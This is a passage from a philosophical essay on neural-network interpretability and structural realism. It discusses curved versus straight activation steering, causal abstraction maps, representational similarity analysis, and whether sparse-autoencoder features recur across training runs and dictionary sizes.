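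To measure this, Wurgaft and colleagues computed how far each output distribution p was from the nearest distribution q on the output curve, using the Bhattacharyya distance, −log Σ√(pᵢqᵢ). This distance is 0 when the two distributions are the same. The table gives its average along each path, and a second measure that I describe below:

| Task | Distance from normal outputs: curve | Distance from normal outputs: straight line | Fit to the curve: path found from behaviour | Fit to the curve: straight line |
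|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weekdays | 0.34 | 0.93 | 0.77 | 0.42 |
| Months | 0.36 | 1.09 | 0.75 | 0.32 |
| Letters | 2.42 | 6.95 | 0.78 | 0.23 |
| Ages | 5.21 | 13.49 | 0.47 | 0.24 |

Following the curve kept the outputs closer to normal by a factor of about 2.8 on average. Even on the curve, the distances from normal for letters and ages were well above zero, so staying on it doesn't guarantee normal outputs.

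The last two columns come from the reverse experiment. Wurgaft and colleagues chose a path along the output curve, searched for activations that would produce each distribution on it, and compared the resulting path with the activation curve. A fit of 1 means the two coincide. In all four tasks, this path was closer to the activation curve than a straight line was, though the fit for ages was only moderate. The search covered only the 32 dimensions along which natural activations vary most, so it could not find very different paths with the same effects. Layer 28 is also near the end of a 32-layer model, where one would expect activations and outputs to have similar geometry.

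Wurgaft and colleagues describe the three kinds of path as shortest paths under different measures of length. A straight line is shortest when a step has the same length everywhere. A density measure makes steps longer where natural activations are rare, so the shortest path stays near the curve. A behavioural measure makes a step as long as the change it causes in the output, like the pulled-back distance described earlier. They conclude that density and behaviour give approximately the same paths. If so, similarity geometry and causal structure agree at least among natural activations, although Davari and colleagues separated them artificially. The experiments support this less directly than the formulas suggest, because the researchers drew a curve through averages instead of computing shortest paths under a density measure.

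Whether an output counts as normal also depends on the task. Every question had one correct answer, so an output divided between two distant days counted as abnormal. Gupta and colleagues found that sentences expressing uncertainty about the day moved activations towards the centre of the ring, so some states inside the ring may be natural in other contexts.

The same study included a small network that predicts the next video frame of a car in a valley. Moving the activations along the curve of car positions moved the car smoothly uphill, while moving them in a straight line blurred the car and then made it jump. Distances along the activation and output curves had a correlation of 0.99, compared with 0.06 for straight-line distances. But the video frames are better evidence than these correlations, because Wurgaft and colleagues calculated the "outputs" from the distances between activations,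 which almost guaranteed close agreement.

Steering along a straight path can also have unintended effects. In *The Shape of Beliefs*, researchers steered Llama 3.2's predictions for a series of numbers from an average of 300 towards 700. On the straight path, the predictions were much more spread out than normal by the time their average reached 500. Steering along the curve kept the spread nearly constant.

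*Curveball Steering* (2026) used artificial activations with adjustable curvature and found that the advantage of curved steering grew with the curvature. *Riemannian-Manifold Steering* (2026) learns its paths from distances among either activations or outputs, without labels for the points on the curve.

### Does the effect belong to the direction?

A structuralist can reply to Hacking that steering tests a displacement from one state to another, never a direction by itself, and that the same displacement can have different effects from different starting points. On the circle of days, moving from Monday to Tuesday means adding (−0.38, 0.78). Adding the same vector to Friday, (−0.90, −0.43), gives (−1.28, 0.35), which is closest to Thursday, a day earlier instead of a day later.

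In ReLU networks, the effect of a step along a direction also depends on the starting point. In the two-unit network from the previous section, increasing x by 1 without leaving a region raises the output by 0, 1, 2 or 3, depending on the region. The same is true of small steps in any network, unless the derivative of the later layers is the same everywhere. A structuralist can conclude that the causal facts are relations between states, and that "the effect of the direction" is shorthand for many such relations.

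This reply is weaker than it seems. An electron also behaves differently in different fields, but its fixed charge explains the variation, so the variation is no reason to deny that electrons exist. The realist needs something similarly constant in the network. For the days of the week, that would be a rotation by a seventh of a turn, which moves each day to the next. This rotation again supports realism about the plane, but not about any single direction in it.

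For other features, the realist can answer that a direction does have similar effects in many contexts. The best evidence for this comes from Jørgensen and Hansen, who tested each feature on 20 unrelated instructions. A direction that made the model write about baseball only in a narrow set of states would probably not have scored well. But they report averages, so a feature could still fail on some instructions. A more direct test would apply one direction at one strength in many contexts and measure how much its effect varies.

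The results for days are consistent with this, because the two kinds of feature differ. Goodfire accepts that steering vectors work robustly where the underlying geometry is linear. Wurgaft and colleagues studied only concepts with a known arrangement, and say that more abstract concepts, such as persuasion, remain untested. Even for days, the straight and curved paths begin and end at the same activations, so someone who only wants the answer "Thursday" can use the straight displacement. The curve matters only for the states in between.

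Steering is a problem for eliminative structural realists, who have to explain why steering along some directions has repeatable effects. It is less of a problem for the moderate ontic view, which already counts a direction's effects among its relations, and for the epistemic view, which holds that we can know those effects without knowing the direction's nature.

### What if any map is allowed?

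Both sides assume that a successful intervention reveals something about the network. *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (Sutter, Minder and colleagues, 2025) shows that whether it does depends on which interventions researchers allow.

Causal abstraction is a method for testing whether a network implements a certain algorithm. Researchers look for a map that translates the network's activations into the algorithm's variables. They then run the network on one input, replace the part of the activation that supposedly holds a variable with the corresponding part from another input, and check whether the output changes as the algorithm predicts. The share of correct predictions is called the interchange intervention accuracy. If the map can only rotate or reflect activation space, each variable corresponds to a set of directions. A nonlinear map can assign variables to curved coordinates.

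Sutter and colleagues prove that if the map can be any reversible function, a perfect one exists for any algorithm and any network that meet five conditions:

- The possible inputs are countable.
- Different inputs produce different activations at every layer.
- Every layer has activations that lead to each possible output.
- The network has enough units, in a suitable order, to match the algorithm's steps.
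- The network and the algorithm both solve the task.

Roughly, the activation still identifies the input, so a complicated enough map can compute what the algorithm would output and return an activation that produces that output. Sutter and colleagues call this a form of extreme overfitting.

The same result held in experiments, even without the last condition. The experiments used sentences such as "Friends Juana and Kristi found a mango at the bar. Kristi gave it to", where the right continuation is "Juana". The algorithm had one intermediate variable, which recorded the order of the names. With nonlinear maps, the algorithm fitted untrained, randomly initialised language models almost perfectly. It also fitted small trained models that could not do the task.

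Newman objected to Russell that some relation with a given formal structure always exists among enough objects. Similarly, some map to a given algorithm exists for almost any network. A structuralist who replaces directions with causal structure therefore has to claim more than that the activations have a certain causal structure under some map. Requiring features to be directions, which the structuralist wanted to avoid, was one way to give that claim content. In the experiment with names, the accuracy of linear maps roughly followed the model's progress during training. Sutter and colleagues consider this suggestive evidence for linear representations, but say they cannot justify the intuition formally.

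Wurgaft and colleagues propose a different restriction, fitting the curve to natural activations before intervening, so that researchers can't keep adjusting it to get the right outputs. This is a sensible safeguard, although they also used the known order of the days to draw the curve. Drawing curves through the same averages in the wrong order would show how much the result depends on using the known order.

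Testing a map on new cases is another safeguard. Sutter and colleagues' maps failed when trained on one set of names and tested on another. Wurgaft and colleagues steered prompts from the same tasks that had supplied their averages, so it is still unknown whether their curve for weekdays would also work in ordinary text about weekdays. The SAE features in Jørgensen and Hansen's study passed a harder test in this respect, because the instructions were unrelated to the posts used to choose the features.

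## Does similarity structure settle what a network represents?

When clamping a feature makes a model write about baseball, researchers usually say that the feature represents baseball. Philosophers distinguish the vehicle of a representation, which is the state that does the representing, such as an activation or a printed word, from its content, which is what the representation is about. The word "Monday" has six letters but the day does not, so a fact about the vehicle need not be a fact about the content.

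Distances, angles and causal effects among activations are relations among vehicles. Some structuralists make the stronger claim that these relations also determine content, so that an activation is about Monday because of its position among the other activations. If so, someone with the complete table of distances who had never seen the inputs could in principle work out what each activation was about.

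### An older dispute about state spaces

In 1989 Paul Churchland argued that a neural network captures similarity of meaning in the closeness of its activations. In *How Can I Know What You Think?*, Laakso and Cottrell (1998) write that this view is attractive partly because it would explain why people largely agree about which things are similar, and why they recognise a word faster after a related one.

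In 1992 Jerry Fodor and Ernest Lepore criticized the view, which they called "state-space semantics". They argued that your concept of a dog can occupy the same position as mine only if our two spaces have the same dimensions. But to decide whether two dimensions are the same, we would have to compare what they mean, which is the original problem. Networks with different numbers of units do not even have the same number of dimensions. They also objected that the view leads to holism, on which the content of each thought depends on the content of all the others. What I mean by "dog" would depend on what I mean by "lightbulb", and they argued that this would make communication and language learning impossible.

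Laakso and Cottrell accept that relations determine meaning, but argue that we can compare the relations. They propose that points in two spaces represent the same thing if they have the same distances to the other points in their own space, regardless of what the dimensions mean or how many there are. They measured the distance between every pair of activations in each network and correlated the two lists of distances. This method was named RSA ten years later. A longer version of their reply appeared in 2000.

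To test the method, they trained small networks to sort 627 colour samples into red, yellow, green, blue and purple. They presented the samples in four codes, which they compared to the senses of different species. Three codes gave the intensity of light at 12 wavelengths, in different number formats. The fourth gave only the sample's serial number in the data set. The correlations between distances in the hidden layer were above 0.87 for networks with the same code, above 0.8 for networks with different intensity codes, and somewhat lower when intensity-code networks were compared with serial-number networks. The number of hidden units made little difference. In a second experiment, networks with three to ten hidden units had an average correlation of about 0.93 when they used the same code.

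This answers the objection that we cannot compare networks with different units well, but it gives weaker support to the claim about content. Two of the intensity codes were almost perfectly correlated before any training, and the third had a correlation of about 0.6 with both. All the networks also learned to give the same five answers, which tends to make a hidden layer group samples by answer.

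The serial-number networks create a further difficulty. They received no information about light, and could learn the task only because the data set listed the samples by colour. If their distances had matched those of the other networks perfectly, Laakso and Cottrell would have had to say that both kinds of network represented the same things. But one could just as well say that the serial-number networks represented positions in a list while the others represented colours.

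Laakso and Cottrell also assume that we can label each point with the stimulus that produced it, but distances do not supply these labels. RSA needs them too, because it matches inputs instead of units. A high score therefore shows that two sets of labelled points have similar arrangements, but not that anyone could recover the labels from the arrangement.

### Coding inputs by their similarities

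Later work put Laakso and Cottrell's idea to practical use. In 2022 Luca Moschella and colleagues introduced relative representations, which describe an input by its similarities to a fixed list of other inputs, called anchors, instead of by its coordinates. The earlier layer with activations for cat, dog and car shows how this works. If the cat and the car are the anchors and we measure similarity by the cosine of the angle between activations, the codes for the dog are:

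| Version of the layer | Activation for dog | Similarity to cat | Similarity to car |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | (1, 1) | 0.71 | −0.89 |
| Rotated | (−0.2, 1.4) | 0.71 | −0.89 |
| Second unit tripled | (1, 3) | 0.32 | −0.89 |

The rotation changes both coordinates but not the code. If two networks differ only by a rotation and a uniform rescaling, every input gets the same code in both, so a layer trained on one network's codes also works on the other's. But somebody first has to show both networks the same anchors and list them in the same order. If we swapped the anchors in one network, its code for the dog would become (−0.89, 0.71) and would no longer match the other network's code.

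Rishi Jha and colleagues removed this requirement in 2025 by translating text embeddings from one model's space into another's without paired examples. Without pairs, a translator has to work from the overall shapes of the two clouds of embeddings. A lopsided cloud fits over another of the same shape in only one way, whereas a perfectly round one would fit in infinitely many. This kind of translation is stronger evidence for a structuralist than relative representations are, because the translator isn't given any matching points. But it only links one model's embeddings to another's, so if we could not interpret either model, the translation would not tell us what their embeddings represent.

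### Reading digits from the weights

Lässig (2025), in *Unambiguous Representations in Neural Networks*, tried to work out what a network represents from its internal relations. The motivation came from theories of consciousness in which a brain's state determines what it represents, without an outside interpreter. Lässig trained 1,000 networks in the standard way to classify handwritten digits from the MNIST data set, left another 1,000 untrained, and trained a third 1,000 with dropout, which randomly switches off hidden units during training.

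Each network has ten output units, one per digit, and each unit has a list of 50 incoming weights. Lässig shuffled the units and computed the cosine similarity between every pair of lists. The task was to work out from these similarities which unit stood for which digit. The similarities are between the directions that the network uses to read out digits, not between its activations for different inputs.

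The first method averaged the similarity tables of five networks whose units Lässig had labelled, and then tried all 3,628,800 orderings of a new network's units to find the one closest to this reference. The second method trained another neural network, the decoder, on 800 labelled networks. The share of units identified correctly was:

| Training | Comparison with reference | Trained decoder |
|---|---|---|
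| None | 12% | 10% |
| Standard | 38% | 25% |
| With dropout | 100% | 75% |

Guessing would give 10%. The standard and dropout networks classified digits about equally well, so a network's task performance does not by itself determine how clearly the relations identify a unit. The decoder did much worse when it received only one unit's similarities to the others, without the similarities among those others.

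Lässig concludes that relational structure alone determines what each unit of a dropout network represents, but the experiment supports a narrower claim, because both methods relied on labelled networks that had learned the same ten digits. Someone would need similar help, from an atlas or memory of a map, to identify ten European cities from an unlabelled table of the distances between them. Lässig acknowledges that the measurements assume a known context, including the data set and the type of network, but thinks that a decoder could infer this context too. One decoder correctly identified whether a dropout network had learned digits or pictures of clothing 99.8% of the time, but it had only those two options and had been trained on labelled examples of both.

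Lässig also answers the objection that the decoder is itself an outside interpreter, replying that a decoder that works across many networks discovers structure instead of imposing it. This fairly describes how the decoder finds the arrangement, but the names of the digits still came from outside.

### Which point is Monday?

When Lässig compared only two output units at a time, accuracy fell to 50%, the same as guessing. Two units have a single similarity between them, and it is the same in both directions, so it cannot be used to tell which unit is which. Larger structures can have the same problem if they are symmetric.

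The distances between points in a regular heptagon of weekdays do not settle which point is Monday. Seven names can be assigned to seven points in 7! = 5,040 ways. Suppose we already know that the points stand for the days of the week and that neighbouring days are next to each other. Monday can then go on any of the seven points and Tuesday on either side of it, which fixes the rest, so 14 assignments remain. Lässig measures ambiguity by the entropy over the possible interpretations. By this measure, the distances reduce the ambiguity of the whole assignment from log₂ 5,040, or about 12.3 bits, to log₂ 14, or about 3.8 bits. But each point is Monday in two of the 14 assignments, so the ambiguity about Monday is still log₂ 7, or about 2.8 bits, which is the maximum for seven points.

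Further relations can break the symmetry. Suppose the layer also has an activation for "weekend", equally close to Saturday and Sunday and further from the other days. If we know which activation this is, only two assignments are left. Wednesday must be the point opposite the weekend, but Monday and Friday could still change places. An activation for "church" that was closer to Sunday than to Saturday would settle the rest.

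This depends on knowing which activations stand for "weekend" and "church". If the nine points were unlabelled, we could still tell them apart, because each would have its own pattern of distances, but we could not say what any of them was about. Likewise, the unequal gaps between weekdays in Llama may distinguish the days without showing which one is Monday. Points can differ in content by virtue of their places in a structure only if the structure has no symmetry, but the lack of symmetry does not determine what those contents are.

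Links to inputs and outputs can settle which activation represents which day when distances alone cannot. If we give the model the word "Monday" and see which activation it produces, two assignments remain, one for each direction around the circle. Entering any second day leaves only one, so the geometry identifies the other five, although in practice researchers can enter all seven names. An output could also identify a day, for example if inserting an activation made the model answer "Tuesday". Similarity structure can extend content from a few points to many, as the anchors do in relative representations, but some points must get their content in another way.

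### The same geometry from different features

Even if we know which input produced each activation, similar geometry does not guarantee similar content. Dujmović, Bowers and colleagues (2022), in *Obstacles to inferring mechanistic similarity using Representational Similarity Analysis*, describe one system that responds only to shininess and another that responds only to shape. Glossy balloons and light bulbs are alike in both respects, and dogs differ from them in both. On a set of such images, the distances between activations could be nearly the same in the two systems, even though the systems represent different properties.

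To show that this can happen in trained networks, they trained an image-recognition network on CIFAR-10 and measured the typical distance between its activations for each pair of the ten classes. They then chose a position in the image plane for each class, so that the distances between the positions had a rank correlation above 0.9 with the activation distances between the classes. In a copy of the data set, they marked every image with a single pixel at the position for its class, and they trained a second network on this copy.

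The second network relied entirely on the pixel. It classified marked images perfectly but performed near chance on unmarked ones, while the first network ignored the pixel. On marked images, the RSA score between the two was about as high as between two normally trained networks, but on unmarked images it was low. The score was also much lower for networks trained with pixels whose positions did not follow the distances between the classes, so sharing the same classes was not enough to produce the high score.

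Dujmović and colleagues repeated the experiment with recordings from the inferior temporal cortex of macaques, using a small white patch instead of a pixel. A network that relied on the patch matched the macaque data as closely as a network trained on natural images did.

These results depend on pixel positions chosen to imitate a known geometry, and such a match would be an unlikely coincidence in practice. In their last experiment, on human brain data, Dujmović and colleagues therefore placed the pixels by hand, following only the hierarchy of the categories. Pixels for living things were closer to one another than to those for inanimate objects, and pixels for faces were closer to one another than to those for bodies. With these positions, the network matched the human data as well as a normally trained network did, and significantly better than with random positions. Many properties of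 real images probably follow the same hierarchy, since dogs and cats resemble each other more than either resembles an aeroplane in shape, colour and texture. But Dujmović and colleagues say that their experiments do not show that such confounds explain any published result.

A holist could accept all this and still insist that the two networks represent the same things, because content consists in the relations. Shimon Edelman's slogan for this view was "representation is representation of similarities". Dujmović and colleagues reply that the relations depend on which images are used, so two networks may have the same content on one set of images and different content on another. They add that holists lose information many researchers want, such as whether a visual system recognises objects by shape or by reflectance.

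The first reply is a problem only for a holist who considers just one set of inputs. If structure includes the activations for every possible image, the pixel network and the normal network have very different structures. A picture of a dog with the aeroplane's pixel would be close to the aeroplanes in the pixel network and close to the dogs in the normal one. So the experiments show that matching tables don't guarantee matching content, but they don't refute the claim that the complete pattern of responses fixes content. To get that pattern, though, we have to know which image produced each activation, which goes beyond the relations among activations.

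### Which vehicles does RSA compare?

Grujičić argues in *Deep convolutional neural networks are not mechanistic explanations of object recognition* that representational similarity analysis (RSA) determines neither the vehicles of representation nor their content. Some philosophers and neuroscientists think that image-recognition networks explain how the brain recognises objects, because the two have similar representational geometry. For this to be so, the network would have to share the main parts of the brain's mechanism, which Grujičić takes to be the vehicles of representation.

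The vehicles that RSA compares depend on the measure of dissimilarity. Researchers who use correlation distance treat only the pattern across units as carrying information, whereas straight-line distance also includes the overall strength of the response. Grujičić cites a study in which Ramírez and colleagues asked whether neurons in a brain area that responds to faces each prefer one view of a face or respond equally to a view and its mirror image. The data favoured the first hypothesis under correlation distance but fitted both under straight-line distance. Grujičić finds that researchers rarely check which measure is relevant to recognising objects, and suggests testing whether networks that count as similar under a given measure also make similar mistakes.

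Grujičić challenges the inference from matching geometry to shared content. People recognise objects mainly by shape, whereas many image-recognition networks rely on texture, yet the networks' geometry resembles that of human cortex. Kieval had argued that geometries match because both systems contain the same causal patterns linking their mechanisms to the stimuli. But if one system relies on shape and the other on texture, matching geometry does not show that they share those patterns.

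The argument about vehicles matters less when researchers compare two artificial networks, because they can inspect and change the mechanisms directly instead of relying on RSA. The argument about content applies to networks as much as to brains. Knowing every weight allows researchers to test whether a network responds to a dog's shape or its fur, but it does not by itself settle which of the two an activation is about.

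### Structures that a system uses

If similarity structure is not enough for content, one option is to also require that the system use that structure. Williams (2025), in *Can structural correspondences ground real world representational content in Large Language Models?*, notes that almost any structure corresponds to something. The distances among a frog's neural states might by chance match the distances among asteroids in another galaxy, but the frog does not represent asteroids. Williams therefore asks whether the system's processing responds to the internal relations, and whether its success at a task depends on how well those relations match the thing represented.

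As evidence on the first question, Williams cites work by Merullo and colleagues, who took a vector that a language model adds when it goes from "Poland" to "Warsaw". Adding the same vector to the state for "China" could produce "Beijing", although the intervention had no effect in 37% of cases. The evidence on the circle of days is mixed. Moving an activation around the circle changed Mistral's answers, whereas GPT-2 has the circle but mostly fails at questions that would require it. By Williams's test, the same shape could represent the week in Mistral but not in GPT-2.

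The second question is harder for models that deal only with text. Researchers have found that language models arrange colour words somewhat as people arrange colours. The models might be using a correspondence with the colours themselves, or only with the way people use colour words, which has a similar structure. Similarly, entering the word "Monday" ties an activation to the word, but showing that the activation is about the day takes a further argument.

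Williams suggests looking at what training rewarded. Suppose Poland moved its capital to Kraków but most people had not yet heard. A model that still answered "Warsaw" would be wrong if its task was to state facts, but right if its task was to predict the next word. Ordinary pre-training rewards only prediction. Later training on human ratings can reward true answers, so a model trained this way is a better candidate for representing cities and days themselves.

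This account implies that two networks with identical weights could represent different things because they had different histories. Lässig started from the opposite view, that a system's internal state settles what it represents. A structuralist who accepts Williams's account can still hold that relations are all we can know of the vehicles, or all there is to them. But an activation's content would then depend partly on the network's history, which nobody could read from its geometry or even its weights.

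## Does structure survive when interpretability methods are replaced?

Researchers have changed their minds several times about what parts an activation divides into. They started with single neurons, moved on to directions and dictionary features, and some now prefer manifolds. In the philosophy of science, the main argument for structural realism rests on a similar series of abandoned entities, which raises the question of whether the argument also works for neural networks.

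### Worrall's argument

Worrall wanted to reconcile two arguments with opposite conclusions. One, the no-miracles argument, supports realism. In 1975 Hilary Putnam called realism "the only philosophy that doesn't make the success of science a miracle". If electrons didn't exist, it would be an astonishing coincidence that theories about them predict so much.

The pessimistic induction, best known from a 1981 paper by Larry Laudan, is an argument for doubting that the entities in current scientific theories exist. Successful past theories relied on things that do not exist according to current science, such as the ether and caloric, a fluid that physicists once identified with heat. Current theories are no different in kind, so we should expect scientists to abandon the entities in them too.

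Many realists reply that we should believe only mature theories that predicted something new, but this standard doesn't exclude the ether theory. Siméon Poisson derived from Fresnel's wave theory that the shadow of a small disc should have a bright spot at its centre, and François Arago then observed the spot.

Worrall looked instead at what physicists kept. Fresnel thought of light as a vibration in an elastic solid, the ether, and worked out how much of it a surface such as glass reflects. Suppose light arrives at an angle i from the perpendicular and continues into the glass at an angle r. For light that vibrates at right angles to the plane containing the ray and the perpendicular, the ratio of the reflected to the incoming amplitude is, apart from its sign,

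sin(i − r) / sin(i + r).

For light that vibrates within that plane, it is

tan(i − r) / tan(i + r).

If i is 45° and r is 28.1°, as in ordinary glass, the ratios are 0.30 and 0.09. Maxwell's theory gives the same equations. Only the meaning of "amplitude" changed, from the motion of the ether to the strength of a field.

Frigg and Votsis explain that an equation specifies a relation among numbers, and that this relation does not depend on what the numbers measure. Worrall concluded that "the continuity is one of form or structure, not of content" (quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy). If we believe only the structure, the loss of the ether does not threaten that belief. Fresnel's success is no miracle either, because he was right about the structure.

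Old equations rarely survive as neatly as Fresnel's. More often, they follow from the new ones only in some limit. Niels Bohr's correspondence principle, for example, requires quantum models to reduce to classical ones in the limit of large numbers of particles.

### Did Worrall choose the structure afterwards?

After scientists replace a theory, anyone can see which parts they kept. If realists then call those parts "structure" and the rest "content", structure survives by definition, and the labels don't help anyone decide which parts of a current theory to believe. Kyle Stanford raised this kind of objection against Stathis Psillos and other realists who believe only the parts of a theory that were essential to its success. Maxwell still believed in an ether, so even he did not separate structure from content where later realists did.

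Worrall can answer that equations are easy to identify in advance. But Fresnel's theory also relied on mathematics that described the ether as an elastic solid, and physicists did not keep all of it. Believing all of a theory's equations is therefore too generous, and we can't believe only the ones that will survive because we don't know in advance which those are.

Psillos argues instead that "ether" referred to the electromagnetic field all along. Worrall thinks this misses the point, because scientists can keep a word while radically changing their account of what it refers to.

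### From neurons to manifolds

None of the researchers who developed the methods in the table presents them as a case for structural realism. Applied to networks, Worrall's argument would require a list like this one:

| Change | Posit dropped | Relations kept |
|---|---|---|
| From neurons to probe directions | Each neuron stands for one property | How inputs score on each neuron, which is now one direction among many |
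| From probe directions to SAE features | Researchers must choose and label the properties in advance | Linear readouts |
| From early SAEs to later variants | One particular dictionary, and one rule for which features are active | Each activation as a sum of a few directions |
| From SAE features to parts of the weights | Directions in activation space are the basic units | The network's mapping from inputs to outputs |
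| From SAE features to manifolds and blocks | Each direction has a meaning of its own | The subspaces that groups of directions span, and the arrangement of points in them |

With probes, a property no longer needed a neuron of its own, and with SAEs, researchers no longer had to choose the property.

Later SAEs differ mainly in how they select active features. A TopK SAE keeps the k largest activations and sets the others to zero. A BatchTopK SAE applies the limit to a whole batch of inputs, so some inputs can have more active features than others. A JumpReLU SAE learns a separate activation threshold for each feature.

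Parameter decomposition, which researchers at Apollo Research introduced in 2025, divides a network's weights instead of its activations. The parts must sum to the original weights, and training favours decompositions in which only a few parts matter for any one input. Goodfire's block-sparse featurizer still works on activations, but its unit is a subspace.

The list is vulnerable to Kyle Stanford's objection because it records, in hindsight, what survived. It also makes the history look tidier than it was, since researchers developed several of these methods at the same time and still use most of them.

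### Do two runs find the same features?

SAE features may not even survive a second run of the same method. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, trained two SAEs on one layer of Pythia 160M, a small language model. Both had 32,768 features and were trained on the same eight billion tokens in the same order. They differed only in the random seed, which sets the starting weights.

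Each feature has an encoder direction, which determines when it is active, and a decoder direction, which it adds to the reconstruction. Paulo and Belrose paired the features of the two SAEs one to one, once to maximize the average cosine similarity between encoder directions and once to maximize it between decoder directions. They counted a feature as shared if it had the same partner in both pairings and both cosine similarities were at least 0.7. Only 42% of the features were shared. For SAEs with about 131,000 features on Llama 3 8B, 30% were shared.

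Training more SAEs reduced the share of unmatched features only slowly. With nine seeds, about 35% of an SAE's features still had no counterpart in any of the other eight SAEs. Many of these features had good explanations. One responded to abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases, and its explanation scored 0.865 out of 1. A feature can therefore be interpretable even if it doesn't appear in another training run.

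Agreement between seeds depends heavily on dictionary size. *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features* (2026) reports that matches between seeds fell from 91.8% with 512 features to 87.0% with 4,096 and 54.5% with 32,768, although the largest SAEs also allowed twice as many active features. *Base Models Know How to Reason, Thinking Models Learn When* (2025) found an average match of 93.3% across five seeds for an SAE with only 15 features.

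Song, Muhamed and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, are more optimistic. They trained TopK SAEs with 16,384 features on Pythia 160M, paired the features of different runs and found an average absolute cosine of about 0.80 between them. This figure averages good and bad matches, so it does not mean that 80% of the features were the same. For each type of SAE, they used the settings that made its runs agree best. Features that were active more often matched better, with an average cosine of 0.964 for the most frequent group and 0.514 for the rarest.

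Song and colleagues found TopK SAEs among the most consistent, whereas Paulo and Belrose found them less stable than older ReLU SAEs. The results may differ partly because Song's ReLU SAEs had many rarely active features, which lowered their average consistency. In *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP*, a survey of 138 studies, Lamsiyah, Danilov and colleagues (2026) warn that differences in design and experimental settings make it harder to draw general conclusions about SAEs.

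The largest repetition gave mixed results. Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026), in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, trained 96 TopK SAEs on one layer of GPT-2 and compared their decoder directions, again with a threshold of 0.7. On average, a feature reappeared in about 75% of the other runs. About 52% of features reappeared in at least 95% of the other runs, and about 10% reappeared in at most 5%. More training reduced the share of these unstable features, but it levelled off at about 8%.

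The unstable features also contributed little to the reconstruction or the model's predictions. Removing some stable features damaged both much more than removing four times as many unstable ones. The pessimistic induction is therefore weaker for SAE features than the 30% figure suggests. About half of the features in this dictionary could have been expected to reappear in the next run, and a plain realist could believe in those.

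### When must two dictionaries agree?

Song and colleagues also adapt a theorem that gives conditions under which two dictionaries must agree. Suppose that every activation is a sum of at most k features, and that no two different such sums give the same activation. If two dictionaries both perfectly reconstruct a sufficiently varied set of these activations, they must contain the same directions, apart from their order and scale. When these conditions hold, the theorem strongly supports plain realism about features.

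The theorem's conditions are demanding, though. It guarantees this for a set of k × C(d, k)² examples, where d is the number of features in the dictionary, k is the number active at a time, and C(d, k) is the number of ways to choose k of the d features. With d = 16 and k = 3, that is 3 × 560² = 940,800 examples. TopK SAEs recovered such a dictionary almost perfectly from 50,000, so an SAE may need less data in practice than the theorem requires. But the theorem also assumes there are no reconstruction errors, and real SAEs have them.

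The theorem doesn't apply to features that share a plane. In the idealised circle of days, the sum of the directions for Monday and Tuesday points in the same direction as the sum for Sunday and Wednesday, and is about 4.05 times as long. The same activation can therefore be described using either pair of features, and we can't choose between the two descriptions by reconstruction accuracy because both are perfect.

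Disagreement between runs doesn't prove there is no correct list of features. In one of Song and colleagues' artificial data sets, there were 80 true features and the SAE had room for 160. The SAEs recovered the true features well, with a score of 0.95, but agreement between runs was only 0.77 because several learned directions could match the same true feature well.

### Do larger dictionaries contain smaller ones?

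If SAEs were converging on a definite list of features, a larger dictionary should contain every feature in a smaller one, plus those the smaller one missed. In *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*, Leask, Bussmann and colleagues (2025) tested this on GPT-2 with eight SAEs of 768 to 98,304 features. They call a list of units canonical if it is unique, complete and atomic, meaning that its units cannot be divided further.

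To test completeness, Leask and colleagues moved features from larger SAEs into smaller ones. Features whose cosine similarity to every feature in the smaller SAE was below 0.7 usually improved its reconstructions, so they contained information it had missed. For example, the SAE with 1,536 features had one for "make sure" that the SAE with 768 lacked. Most features above the threshold made the reconstructions worse unless they replaced the similar features already there.

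A second SAE, called a meta-SAE, was trained on the 49,152 decoder directions of a large SAE to test whether the large SAE's features were atomic. The meta-SAE reconstructed each direction from about four of its 2,304 features. The direction for Albert Einstein was a sum of features for science, famous people, Germany and a few others, including words that start with E. Given descriptions of the meta-SAE features that made up a direction, GPT-4o-mini picked the matching large-SAE feature from five candidates 73% of the time, compared with 20% by chance.

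Sparsity encourages such combinations, just as it favours a single "poodle" feature that includes "dog". The evidence against atomicity is limited, though, because the meta-SAE explained only 55% of the variance of the directions, so "Einstein" may include something the listed parts leave out. But the meta-SAE's features closely resembled those of an ordinary SAE of similar size, which suggests the parts were not just an artefact of decomposing a dictionary twice.

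The result is mixed for a structuralist. The relation of "Einstein" to "science" and "Germany" seems to survive a change of dictionary size, even though "Einstein" is a single unit in one dictionary and a combination in another. But the small SAEs missed some structure altogether, so the larger ones did more than redescribe what the small ones had found.

### Do the subspaces persist?

Bhalla and colleagues suggest that features look unstable because many sets of directions can describe the same manifold. Suppose an SAE covers the circle of days with three directions, 120 degrees apart, and a second run rotates all three by 60 degrees. Each direction then has a cosine of only 0.5 with its nearest counterpart, so none match, although the plane is the same. But if the SAE used seven evenly spaced directions, each would be within 26 degrees of a counterpart after any rotation. Their cosine would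 be at least 0.90, so every feature would match by the usual threshold. One finely divided circle therefore can't explain much instability, though spaces with more dimensions leave more room for disagreement.

Gerasimov and colleagues found evidence for a similar explanation. The main dimensions of the space spanned by one run's unstable features also described other runs' unstable features well. They then built artificial 32-dimensional activations from 80 features in general positions and 20 confined to a single plane. SAEs recovered the 80 almost perfectly, but features in the plane reappeared in only about a quarter of the runs.

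The evidence from GPT-2 is less clear than that from the artificial example. The unstable features effectively spanned about 60% of the dimensions of activation space. A random subspace of that size would contain about 60% of the squared length of a typical vector, so only agreement well above this level is evidence for a shared subspace. Gerasimov and colleagues say their results do not show that every unstable feature arises this way.

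### Do whole feature spaces agree across models?

In *Quantifying Feature Space Universality Across Large Language Models via Sparse Autoencoders*, Lan, Torr and colleagues (2024) asked whether SAEs for different models arrange their features similarly, even if the individual features differ. They paired each feature of one model with the feature of another model whose activity was most strongly correlated with its own on the same tokens. They then compared how the paired features' decoder directions were arranged in each model.

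Between middle layers of Gemma 2 2B and Gemma 2 9B, they got the following scores:

| Measure | Paired by activity | Paired at random |
|---|---|---|
| SVCCA, which looks for matching linear combinations | 0.70 | 0.009 |
| RSA, which compares distances | 0.195 | 0.0004 |

Both scores were well above chance, but stretching affects RSA much more than SVCCA. The feature spaces therefore matched much better after a linear map than in their pairwise distances.

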